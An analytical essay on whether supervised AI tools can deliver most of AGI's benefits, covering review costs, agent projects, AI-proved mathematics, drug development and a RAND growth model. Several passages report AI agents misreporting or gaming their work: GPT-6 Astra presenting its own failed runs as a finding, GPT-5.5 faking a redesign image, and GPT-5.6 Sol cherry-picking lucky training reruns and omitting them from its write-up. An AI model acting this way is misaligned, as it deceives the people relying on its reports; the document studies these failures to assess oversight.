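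Checking slows down ordinary computer work just as code review slows down programming teams. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model, together with updated supporting software, completes tasks on websites 1.9 times as fast as the previous version. If a task used to take the agent ten minutes and the user still needs five more to check it, the whole job gets done less than 1.5 times as fast as before.

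Cost works differently from speed. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of human work at $50 an hour, or $2,000 in total. An agent could do it for $100, and four hours of proper human supervision would add $200, for a total of $300.

| | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $2,000 | – |
| Agent with supervision | $300 | $1,700 |
| Agent alone | $100 | $1,900 |

The supervised agent delivers 89% of the possible saving, which fits the claim that controllable tools could provide most of the benefits. But a competitor without the supervisor can charge a third of the price. Both sides can cite these figures, because one looks at how much customers gain and the other at who wins the contract.

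The table also leaves out work that nobody does now. A customer who values a job at $150 will pay $100 for it but not $300. If there are many such jobs, the loss from supervision is more than the 11% of savings shown in the table, and an estimate of what agents could add to economic growth has to include these jobs.

### When checking is worth the cost

If a reviewer catches every error, reviewing is worthwhile when:

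chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of review + cost of delay

The following figures are invented, but they show how differently this can turn out.

| Task | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected loss | Cost of review and delay | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering printer paper | 2% | $30 | $0.60 | $5 | No |
| Sending a price quote | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | $15 | Yes |
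| Sending a price quote, with a better agent | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 | $15 | No |
| Updating a hospital's dosing software | 0.1% | $5 million | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

As the agent improves, a bad price quote does just as much damage but happens less often, until the company no longer has a financial reason to keep reviewing quotes. Steady progress in reliability can therefore suddenly change how a company works. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks, and finds that AI improves gradually across many tasks, with few abrupt jumps. If so, employers will probably drop reviews one task at a time, as AI becomes reliable enough at each.

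Companies can also limit the damage from errors. An agent with a $100 spending limit can't lose much on one purchase, and a company can undo a bad change to a website in minutes. With these safeguards, an agent may not need approval for each action even if it makes a fair number of mistakes.

The rule's weakest assumption is that review catches every error. If a reviewer catches only half, review has to cost half as much to be worth it. Reviewers can also overrule correct answers. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer corrects 10 of them but wrongly changes 1% of the 980 good decisions. That adds about 10 new mistakes, so the company has paid for 1,000 reviews and still has about 20 errors.

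Something like this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing well among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance.

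### Do people improve on the AI's answer?

A buyer deciding whether to keep a person involved needs to compare the person using AI with the AI alone. Most studies of AI assistance instead compare people who have AI with people who don't.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. In general, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better,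 perhaps because people who know a subject well can tell when the AI is wrong.

Combining people and AI lowered performance on tasks that involved making a decision. The combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, though far fewer experiments covered creative work. The experiments used much weaker AI than today's. If the pattern has held, a person should improve the result on fewer tasks as AI gets stronger.

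Later evidence from medicine points the same way. Commenting for the Science Media Centre on a 2026 paper in *Science*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield highlighted an experiment on managing patients' care. Doctors scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. A hospital could truthfully report that AI improved its doctors' decisions even though, on these figures, the AI did at least as well without them.

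Microsoft's diagnosis study of October 2026 has attracted more attention but is less useful here. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult published cases. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), there were 304 cases, and general physicians got 22% right unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a set of emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

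These results compare the AI with doctors who didn't have it. They are strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist at this exercise, but they don't show whether a doctor using it would do better or worse than the software alone. iNews24 also reports an objection that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on research with real patients.

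Reviewers may also get worse at the job if they rely on AI. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the ones they did without it afterwards. Detection with the AI switched on was also lower than before, at 25.3%, so a different mix of patients or some other change between the two periods may account for part of the fall. Still, a hospital that counts on doctors to catch AI's mistakes should probably make sure they keep practising without it.

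### What agents finished in 2026

The clearest examples of what agents can do with little help come from rewriting software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take about 134 eight-hour days, so the engineer could not have inspected every line closely. Anthropic owns Bun and presumably expected its model to do well on this project.

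GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, puts the AI bill at about $120,000. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the human work and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

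If that team had five people who each cost $250,000 a year, the traditional rewrite would have cost between $1.25 million and $2.5 million. One engineer at the same rate would cost about $73,000 for three and a half months, which brings the total with AI to $193,000, plus the cost of whatever help the team gave. Even if the total were twice that, GitHub would have saved at least two-thirds of the cost while keeping an engineer in charge.

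Rewriting an existing program suits AI agents unusually well, because the old program already specifies what the new one should do and automated tests can compare the two. Much paid work instead starts with a short brief, and the client judges the result when it arrives.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on that sort of work, using 240 real freelance projects that include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

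| AI system | Share of projects a client would accept |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, and they predate GPT-6 Astra. A sixfold improvement in under a year is very fast. But five out of six projects still failed, and buyers can't tell in advance which will succeed. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If each attempt had used all of it, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer charged.

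Agents' success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer, and agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, so length wasn't the main obstacle. Among the agents tested at launch, nearly half of failures involved amateurish work and more than a third involved incomplete work.

High scores on the index still wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in the index and two similar tests are too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

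Epoch AI has tried newer models on its own staff's work, which involves more context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but every output would still have needed revision or been unacceptable. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

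### Can AI do the checking?

If a second AI could review the first one's work, a company could let AI work without a person and still control quality. The Center for AI Safety tried this by pairing each working agent with a critic that opened the files and compared them with the brief. The agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out, which improved the results up to a point.

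An automated judge was much worse at deciding whether finished work was good enough. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To catch that, a reviewer had to open the 3D model and see that it didn't match the picture, and current agents operate 3D software poorly.

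Agents, like people, can take less responsibility when they work in larger groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks. The agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Letting them criticise each other didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. Companies can therefore reduce the problem by assigning roles, though this takes more design work, and adding more agents doesn't replace a competent reviewer.

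### Who answers for mistakes

Customers often want both a correct result and somebody who is responsible for it. Angelo (2026), in a Fortune article about AI diagnosis, quotes the view that patients still "want humans to guide them through life or death decisions". It is hard to predict how long that preference will last, but while it does, a clinic can charge for a doctor's involvement even if the doctor rarely changes the diagnosis.

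Legal liability has a similar effect. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. A company that has to pay for its agent's errors will count the whole loss when it decides whether to review the agent's work. If customers bear the loss, the company may leave the agent unsupervised even when review would cost less than the errors it would prevent. Stricter liability, as Aguirre proposes, would therefore make supervision worthwhile for companies in more cases.

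Liability for mistakes wouldn't necessarily keep a person involved. If an agent makes a $10,000 mistake once in 10,000 jobs, an insurer could cover it for a little over $1 per job, much less than a human review would cost. A company might also hire someone mainly to take the blame. A person who signs off 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which may satisfy a rule about human oversight without catching many errors.

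### Where limited autonomy is enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for a wide range of specialised AI services, each with a bounded job, which together could do what people want from a general agent. Gwern lists it as further reading on the other side of the argument, since Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

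The defence is most convincing for work that is hard to do but easy to check. An agent might try millions of school timetables, and a teacher can confirm in minutes that the chosen one has no clashes. Software with good automated tests is similar, as the rewrites show.

Repetitive physical work also suits narrow autonomy. If a warehouse robot moves a million pallets a year, its owner can measure how often it drops one. Aguirre's standard for autonomous systems requires a measured failure rate. A general office agent's failure rate is much harder to measure because next month's tasks may be unlike any it has done before.

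Supervision adds little delay when another step takes much longer. If a new drug needs six years of clinical trials, a week of human review beforehand adds about 0.3% to the time. The cost of supervision is also small relative to the stakes in large decisions, such as whether a bank should make a $50 million loan.

Some evidence suggests that clients still want people to use AI for them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. However, OpenAI sells AI, and the study would have missed jobs that clients gave straight to an agent instead of posting on Upwork.

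Supervised tools are a poor substitute for agents when decisions must be made in milliseconds, as in high-frequency trading, or when each task is worth less than the time a person would spend checking it. A user who has to approve every decision about sorting email, for example, might as well sort it themselves. Supervised tools also save little time when checking the work means redoing much of it. To find the flaw in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, a researcher had to understand the set-up well enough to see why 22% of the runs had failed. For work like that, an agent may save an expert very little time until it is reliable enough to work without one.

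## How much scientific progress could come from tools alone?

The best evidence for Aguirre's claim that tools are enough comes from biology and medicine, where the slowest steps are experiments and trials that any system, however intelligent, would still have to run. The claim seems weaker in mathematics, where general AI systems in 2026 settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

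### AlphaFold and what it left to laboratories

AlphaFold is the usual example of a scientific tool. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, usually in minutes or hours. By 2022 its developer, Google DeepMind, had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the people behind it shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

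Researchers still choose which proteins to study with AlphaFold and what to do with its predictions. It also depended on five decades of experiments, which produced the roughly 170,000 protein structures DeepMind used to train it. Few other fields have such a large archive of consistent data, so repeating AlphaFold's success elsewhere may first take years of measurement.

A protein's predicted shape leaves most of a biologist's questions unanswered. It can suggest where a drug might attach, but researchers still have to test in cells, animals and patients whether attaching there slows the disease or causes harm.

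### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold medicine back more than a shortage of intelligence does. Javorsky is a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, so their views are not independent. Her argument is directed at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, but most of her reasoning applies to AGI too.

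She points out that by some estimates the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, without a comparable improvement in treatment. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when doctors diagnosed her father with it, and 21.9% fourteen years later.

Javorsky understates how much has changed. The average number of new drugs approved each year in the US roughly doubled between the 2000s and the decade to 2024, though she writes that approvals have been flat for decades. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because people smoke less. Still, the number of medical papers grew far faster than drug approvals rose or the cancer death rate fell, which supports her view that more ideas alone don't produce many more cures.

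For any unsolved problem, she asks whether the obstacle is a lack of intelligence and, if so, whether existing AI could help. The table applies this test to a hypothetical new drug for oesophageal cancer. The durations are invented but roughly realistic. Tools are assumed to halve the time people spend on analysis and paperwork, and agents to remove it.

| Step | Years now | Years with tools | Years with agents | What speeds it up |
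|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein in the tumour to attack | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Tool; agent more so |
| Design a molecule that blocks it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Tool; agent more so |
| Make the molecule and test it in cells and animals | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tool, by ruling out toxic candidates early |
| Design the trials and prepare the applications | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Tool; agent more so |
| Treat patients and see how long they live | 5 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
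| Regulator reviews the results | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tool, if the regulator uses one |
| **Total** | **11** | **8.5** | **7** | |

On these figures, tools save 2.5 of the 4 years that agents would save, and even perfect agents would still leave seven years of work. Javorsky cares most about the trial, which she says nobody can run faster than the disease progresses in human bodies.

Regulators already approve some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer. If AI found better early signs of a drug's effect, more trials could end sooner, although researchers would need some long trials to confirm that the signs were reliable.

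The table also leaves out the failure rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same hospitals and patients would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now. This is probably where more intelligence could help medicine most. But a narrow tool might make those predictions too. Whoever builds it will need good data on how drugs behave in people, which Javorsky says medicine lacks.

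Some obstacles are financial. Doctors try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, which means its maker sells little. An AI that designed a perfect antibiotic wouldn't remove this obstacle, but a government could by paying the maker to keep the drug available.

In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) likewise expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever as AI improves. At a dinner she recounts, an employee of an AI company replied that AGI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". That may be true, but an AI that can talk regulators into anything seems undesirable for drug safety.

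The forecasts on the other side are much bolder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has told investors that AI could eliminate cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called that timeline impossible. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, no drug labelled as AI-discovered has yet reached the market. This is weak evidence about either side's forecast, because a drug that an AI designed in 2023 would probably still be in trials.

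### What AI proved in 2026

In August, an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 hypothesis about how regularly prime numbers occur. The computer-readable proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

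Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The result means that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent, although one can compute its close relative, the determinant. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the problem has served since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the much more famous P versus NP problem.

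OpenAI then settled how fast anyone can multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. With the method taught in schools, doubling a matrix's width and height multiplies the work by 8 (2 to the power 3). OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4, so for very large matrices the same doubling multiplies the work by about 4.8. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected it to be much easier to prove that the exponent must be above 2 than to resolve P versus NP.

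These results are hard to reconcile with von Wendt's 2023 view that narrow AI would be enough. Narrow systems did well in mathematics at first. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised programs reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models reached gold, and it was general models that later solved research problems.

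Aguirre's wider definition of a tool is easier to defend, but whether it covers these systems depends on how much they did by themselves.

### Who proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture?

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a useful case because the record of who did what is fairly clear. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November. The following division of labour comes from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) and Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

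| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Stating the conjecture and showing what it would imply | Aaronson and Andris Ambainis |
| Proving earlier theorems that the proof builds on | David Reimer, Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and others |
| Building the research system and setting it to work | PSI's staff, using a non-public Anthropic model |
| Finding a complete proof | The AI system, by the third day of its run |
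| Checking every step | Lean, a program that verifies proofs |
| Improving the result twice | The AI system, while working on related problems that PSI gave it |
| Reading the proof and explaining it to other experts | Four human computer scientists |

The system made the discovery, but people supplied the question and the reason to care about it. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the result came from the model and how much from PSI's own software. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years, in which case the AI mainly saved time.

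The system fits the definition of Tool AI reasonably well in this use. It worked alone for days, but on one problem, and it produced a proof that Lean could check, so nobody had to take the proof on trust. That check comes close to giving the proof the guarantee that Aguirre demands of autonomous AI, because it makes an error extremely unlikely even if the model is unpredictable. It gives no such assurance about what the model might do during the run, so the developer would also need to keep the model off the internet and away from other systems.

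The underlying model is harder to classify as a tool because it is general-purpose. Someone could connect a similar model to email and a bank account instead of a proof checker. A law that restricted only what AI may do unsupervised would have allowed PSI's proof. A cap on training compute, which Aguirre also proposes, might have prevented the model from being built. Both are ways of forgoing AGI, but mathematicians would lose very little from limits on unsupervised use and possibly a great deal from the cap.

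### Why proofs are easier than experiments

Reading 17.4 million lines at 500 lines an hour would take a full-time mathematician about 17 years. Lean checks the proof automatically, so nobody has to read it all. Somebody still has to confirm that the final statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is a much smaller job. An AI system can therefore try thousands of wrong approaches without wasting mathematicians' time.

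Experimental scientists have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. If an AI predicts what a protein does, a laboratory has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who co-led a study of how scientists use AI, draws this contrast in Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists as part of a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

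Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output, so a saving of seven hours can shrink to about five. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy AI users. METR's trials with programmers also give reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

A growing backlog of ideas can be useful if AI can also pick out the better ones. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a year and one idea in ten works out, so it gets 5 results. If AI gives it 150 ideas of the same quality, 15 of them are good, but the laboratory still tests only 50, gets 5 results and adds 100 ideas to its backlog. If AI can also rank the ideas so that 10 of the good ones are among the 50 tested, the laboratory's results double without new equipment.

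Tools can rank ideas and run more experiments. A robot that mixes chemicals all night is autonomous but narrow. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that such robots can so far do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. An AGI would face the same shortage of capable robots, though it might eventually help design better ones.

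Codreanu and colleagues also find that general language models and specialised models are complements. Scientists use the general ones for analysis, coding and writing, and the specialised ones for predictions in their own fields. Keeping AlphaFold but giving up chatbots would therefore also reduce AlphaFold's value.

Most scientists could keep using AI as they do now under a ban on AGI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. When developing a specific research question, scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

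### Can AI invent a better training method?

AI research lies between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers rather than in a laboratory, but they cost money and their results are noisy.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do a whole research project. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 up to 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to develop a new way to improve an already trained model. It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and apparently reused older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

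Both models reran almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Both models wrote in their notes that this would inflate their results, but GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and a person had to find the problem.

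AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't match one paper on machine learning. This is probably partly because Lean rejects every false proof, whereas a lucky training run looks just like a successful one. An agent that can't tell the difference, or doesn't report it, needs a competent researcher to check its results.

The test compares AI with only one human paper, and newer models scored higher, although they probably knew that paper already. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. So the result is good evidence that fully autonomous AI research was still unreliable in 2026, but not a good basis for predicting 2028. If agents become reliable at this research, the effect on growth could be large, because they could then improve the next generation of agents.

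### Is research the main prize?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy rather than through science.

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett estimate that research accounted for roughly a fifth of that growth, with private and public research each adding about 0.2 percentage points. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge also contributed. They estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in research does.

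Companies also have less reason to automate research than its social value would suggest, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to other people, while a firm that automates its invoicing keeps much more of the gain.

Their accounting probably understates research's contribution to growth. When technology improves, new equipment becomes more profitable and firms buy more of it, so some of the growth credited to equipment is due to earlier discoveries. The standard growth model corrects for this by dividing research's 0.4 points by labour's 0.6 share of output, which gives about 0.67 points, or 35% of growth instead of a fifth. Research still accounts for a minority of growth, so their main conclusion holds.

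National income is also an incomplete measure of what people want. A cheap pill that prevented dementia might add little to GDP, or even reduce it because care homes would close, but most families would still value it enormously.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that researchers do much more than reason. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks that an official survey lists for medical scientists, and for only 1 of the 5 most important. The rest involve handling samples, operating equipment or directing long projects. They expect that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. AI advanced fastest in mathematics, which is almost pure reasoning, while the best agent that the Center for AI Safety had tested by July still failed five out of six freelance projects.

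If Erdil and Barnett are right, relying on tools could deliver most of the scientific progress that AI offers in the near future but lose most of the economic gain. Supporters of forgoing AGI often promise both, but evidence for the scientific claim does little to establish the economic one. Erdil and Barnett also expect broad automation to speed up science itself, for example by building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. If so, limiting automation would eventually slow medicine too, and the delay in cures that Aguirre concedes could be long.

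Their argument is also a problem for AI companies. If AI can replace medical researchers only after it has taken over many ordinary jobs, people who are promised a cure for cancer in exchange for accepting AGI would probably lose their jobs before they saw the cure.

### The answer by field

| Field | What limits progress | What stopping at tools would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Finding proofs | Little if the rules allow long runs by general models in a closed system; a great deal if they don't |
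| Protein shapes and similar prediction problems | Good data | Almost nothing |
| AI research | Computing, and judgement about noisy results | Little with the agents of 2026; possibly a lot with better ones |
| Laboratory biology and chemistry | Experiments | Modest, since narrow robots can do many of the experiments that an AGI would need |
| New medicines | Trials, data and incentives | A year or two per drug at first, and more if AGI would have removed other obstacles |

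The estimate for medicines is the least certain and matters most to the public. It assumes that trials, laboratories and regulators stay roughly as they are, which is reasonable over five years but less so over thirty. By then, an AGI might have built thousands of automated laboratories and learned to predict a drug's effects well enough to shorten many trials. A world with only tools would probably make these advances more slowly.

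## How much growth would an economy limited to tools give up?

The most direct estimate comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma's report for the RAND Corporation. On average across 1,000 simulations, an economy with autonomous agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one with only tools, and its GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times as large. In a typical simulation, its GDP is only about 1.65 times as large, and some other growth models imply that even this is too high for the next few decades.

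### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI helps people work but never works independently. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many agents as their computers allow. The AI in Agent World is more capable than AGI as defined here, which can do most human work rather than all of it.

Both economies start in 2025 with the same people, machines and technology. Their output follows a standard growth equation:

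Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. The exponent α is 0.35, and ω is the number of workers one agent can replace. If a country has one agent per worker and each agent does the work of five people, its effective workforce is six times as large. With the same machines and buildings, its output is 3.2 times as large (6 to the power 0.65).

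Technology improves through research:

new ideas per year = λ × R × A^φ

R is research effort, and λ is a constant set so that technology grows by 0.9% in the first year. With φ at 0.45, doubling A lets each researcher produce only 37% more new ideas, so it then takes about 46% more researchers to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. This is how the model represents ideas getting harder to find.

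In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by a factor between 1.1 and 1.9 to account for the help they get from AI. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, with each AI researcher counted as at least one person.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Extra research output from giving a scientist an AI tool | 10% to 90% |
| Workers that one agent can replace | 1 to 10 |
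| Researchers that one agent can replace | 1 to 20 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing for AI | 0.3% to 10% |
| Agents that one unit of computing can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| First year in which agents can multiply faster than hardware does | 2026 to 2030 |

Each simulation draws a random value from every range and runs both economies for 20 years. In every simulation, the price of computing falls by 15% a year until it has dropped by 99%. Sytsma labels the ranges for agents either "highly speculative" or "pure speculation", so the 1,000 simulations show what the assumptions imply but not how likely each outcome is.

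### A few very fast simulations

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

The median growth rates imply a much smaller gap than 3.55 times. An economy growing at 2% for 20 years becomes 1.49 times as large, and one growing at 4.6% becomes 2.46 times as large, so the second ends up 1.65 times as large as the first. Even the mean growth rates imply a gap of only about 2.1 times.

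The 3.55 figure is an average of final GDPs, so a few enormous economies can dominate it. If nine simulations in ten ended with a gap of 1.65 and the tenth with a gap of 20.6, the average would be 3.55. In some of Sytsma's simulations, Agent World ends up hundreds of times richer or more, an outcome he says readers should treat with caution.

A 1.65-fold gap in GDP is still large. At 2% growth, Tool World would take until about 2070 to reach the median Agent World's 2045 GDP.

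Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of simulations, by 0.1 percentage points on average. This happens when agents are few and not very productive. It is probably also an artifact of the model, since the Agent World equation gives human researchers no help from AI tools.

Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold. Growth is barely higher than in Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045 when they make up 90% or more. He infers that partial use of agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits, which would weaken the case for a compromise.

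But much of the threshold comes from measuring agents as a share. At 10% there is one agent for every nine human researchers. The number of agents per human researcher is one at 50%, nine at 90% and 999 at 99.9%. Some economies in the top group therefore have over a hundred times as many agents per human researcher as others in that group. The share also results from the other assumptions, because simulations with cheap, capable agents end up with many of them. So the finding doesn't show what would happen if a government allowed agents in half of all laboratories.

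### Why tools do so little in this model

In Tool World, twenty years of AI tools raise GDP by only 3%. The gain is small because AI doesn't appear in the model's first equation. Tools help researchers, who are about 0.5% of the population, and everyone else benefits only from the resulting technology. The assistant that made customer-support workers 15% more productive would add nothing to GDP in this model.

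If tools instead made the average worker 15% more productive by 2045, Tool World's GDP would be about 15% higher once investment had caught up, and the median gap would fall from 1.65 to 1.44. Tools would have to raise productivity by 65% to close the gap. It would shrink less if people in Agent World used the same tools, though human work would matter less in an economy full of agents.

Anthropic's model of the US economy gives tools a direct role in production. In its extreme scenario for 2030, using AI only to assist workers added roughly half as much GDP as mostly replacing them. In the RAND model, which leaves tools out of ordinary work, tools deliver about 1% of the mean gain from agents. The two models cover different periods and amounts of AI, but the contrast shows that much of RAND's gap comes from this omission.

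Sytsma's assumptions about agents, meanwhile, are favourable. Agents are perfect substitutes for workers, so no job is left that only a person can do. People who lose their jobs find other productive work at once or enjoy the leisure. There are no wars or accidents, and electricity shortages don't explicitly limit the number of agents. Most importantly, he assumes that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. He acknowledges these assumptions and presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit of agents.

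It isn't a strict upper bound, though. Sytsma may be too pessimistic about how many agents a unit of computing can run, which is the assumption that affects the results most. His unit is the work a computer doing 10^15 operations a second does in a day. He cites an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so an agent as efficient as a brain, working office hours, would need only about a quarter of a unit per day. The lowest requirement he considers is 100 units. If AI became anywhere near as efficient as a brain, Agent World would have far more agents than in any of his simulations.

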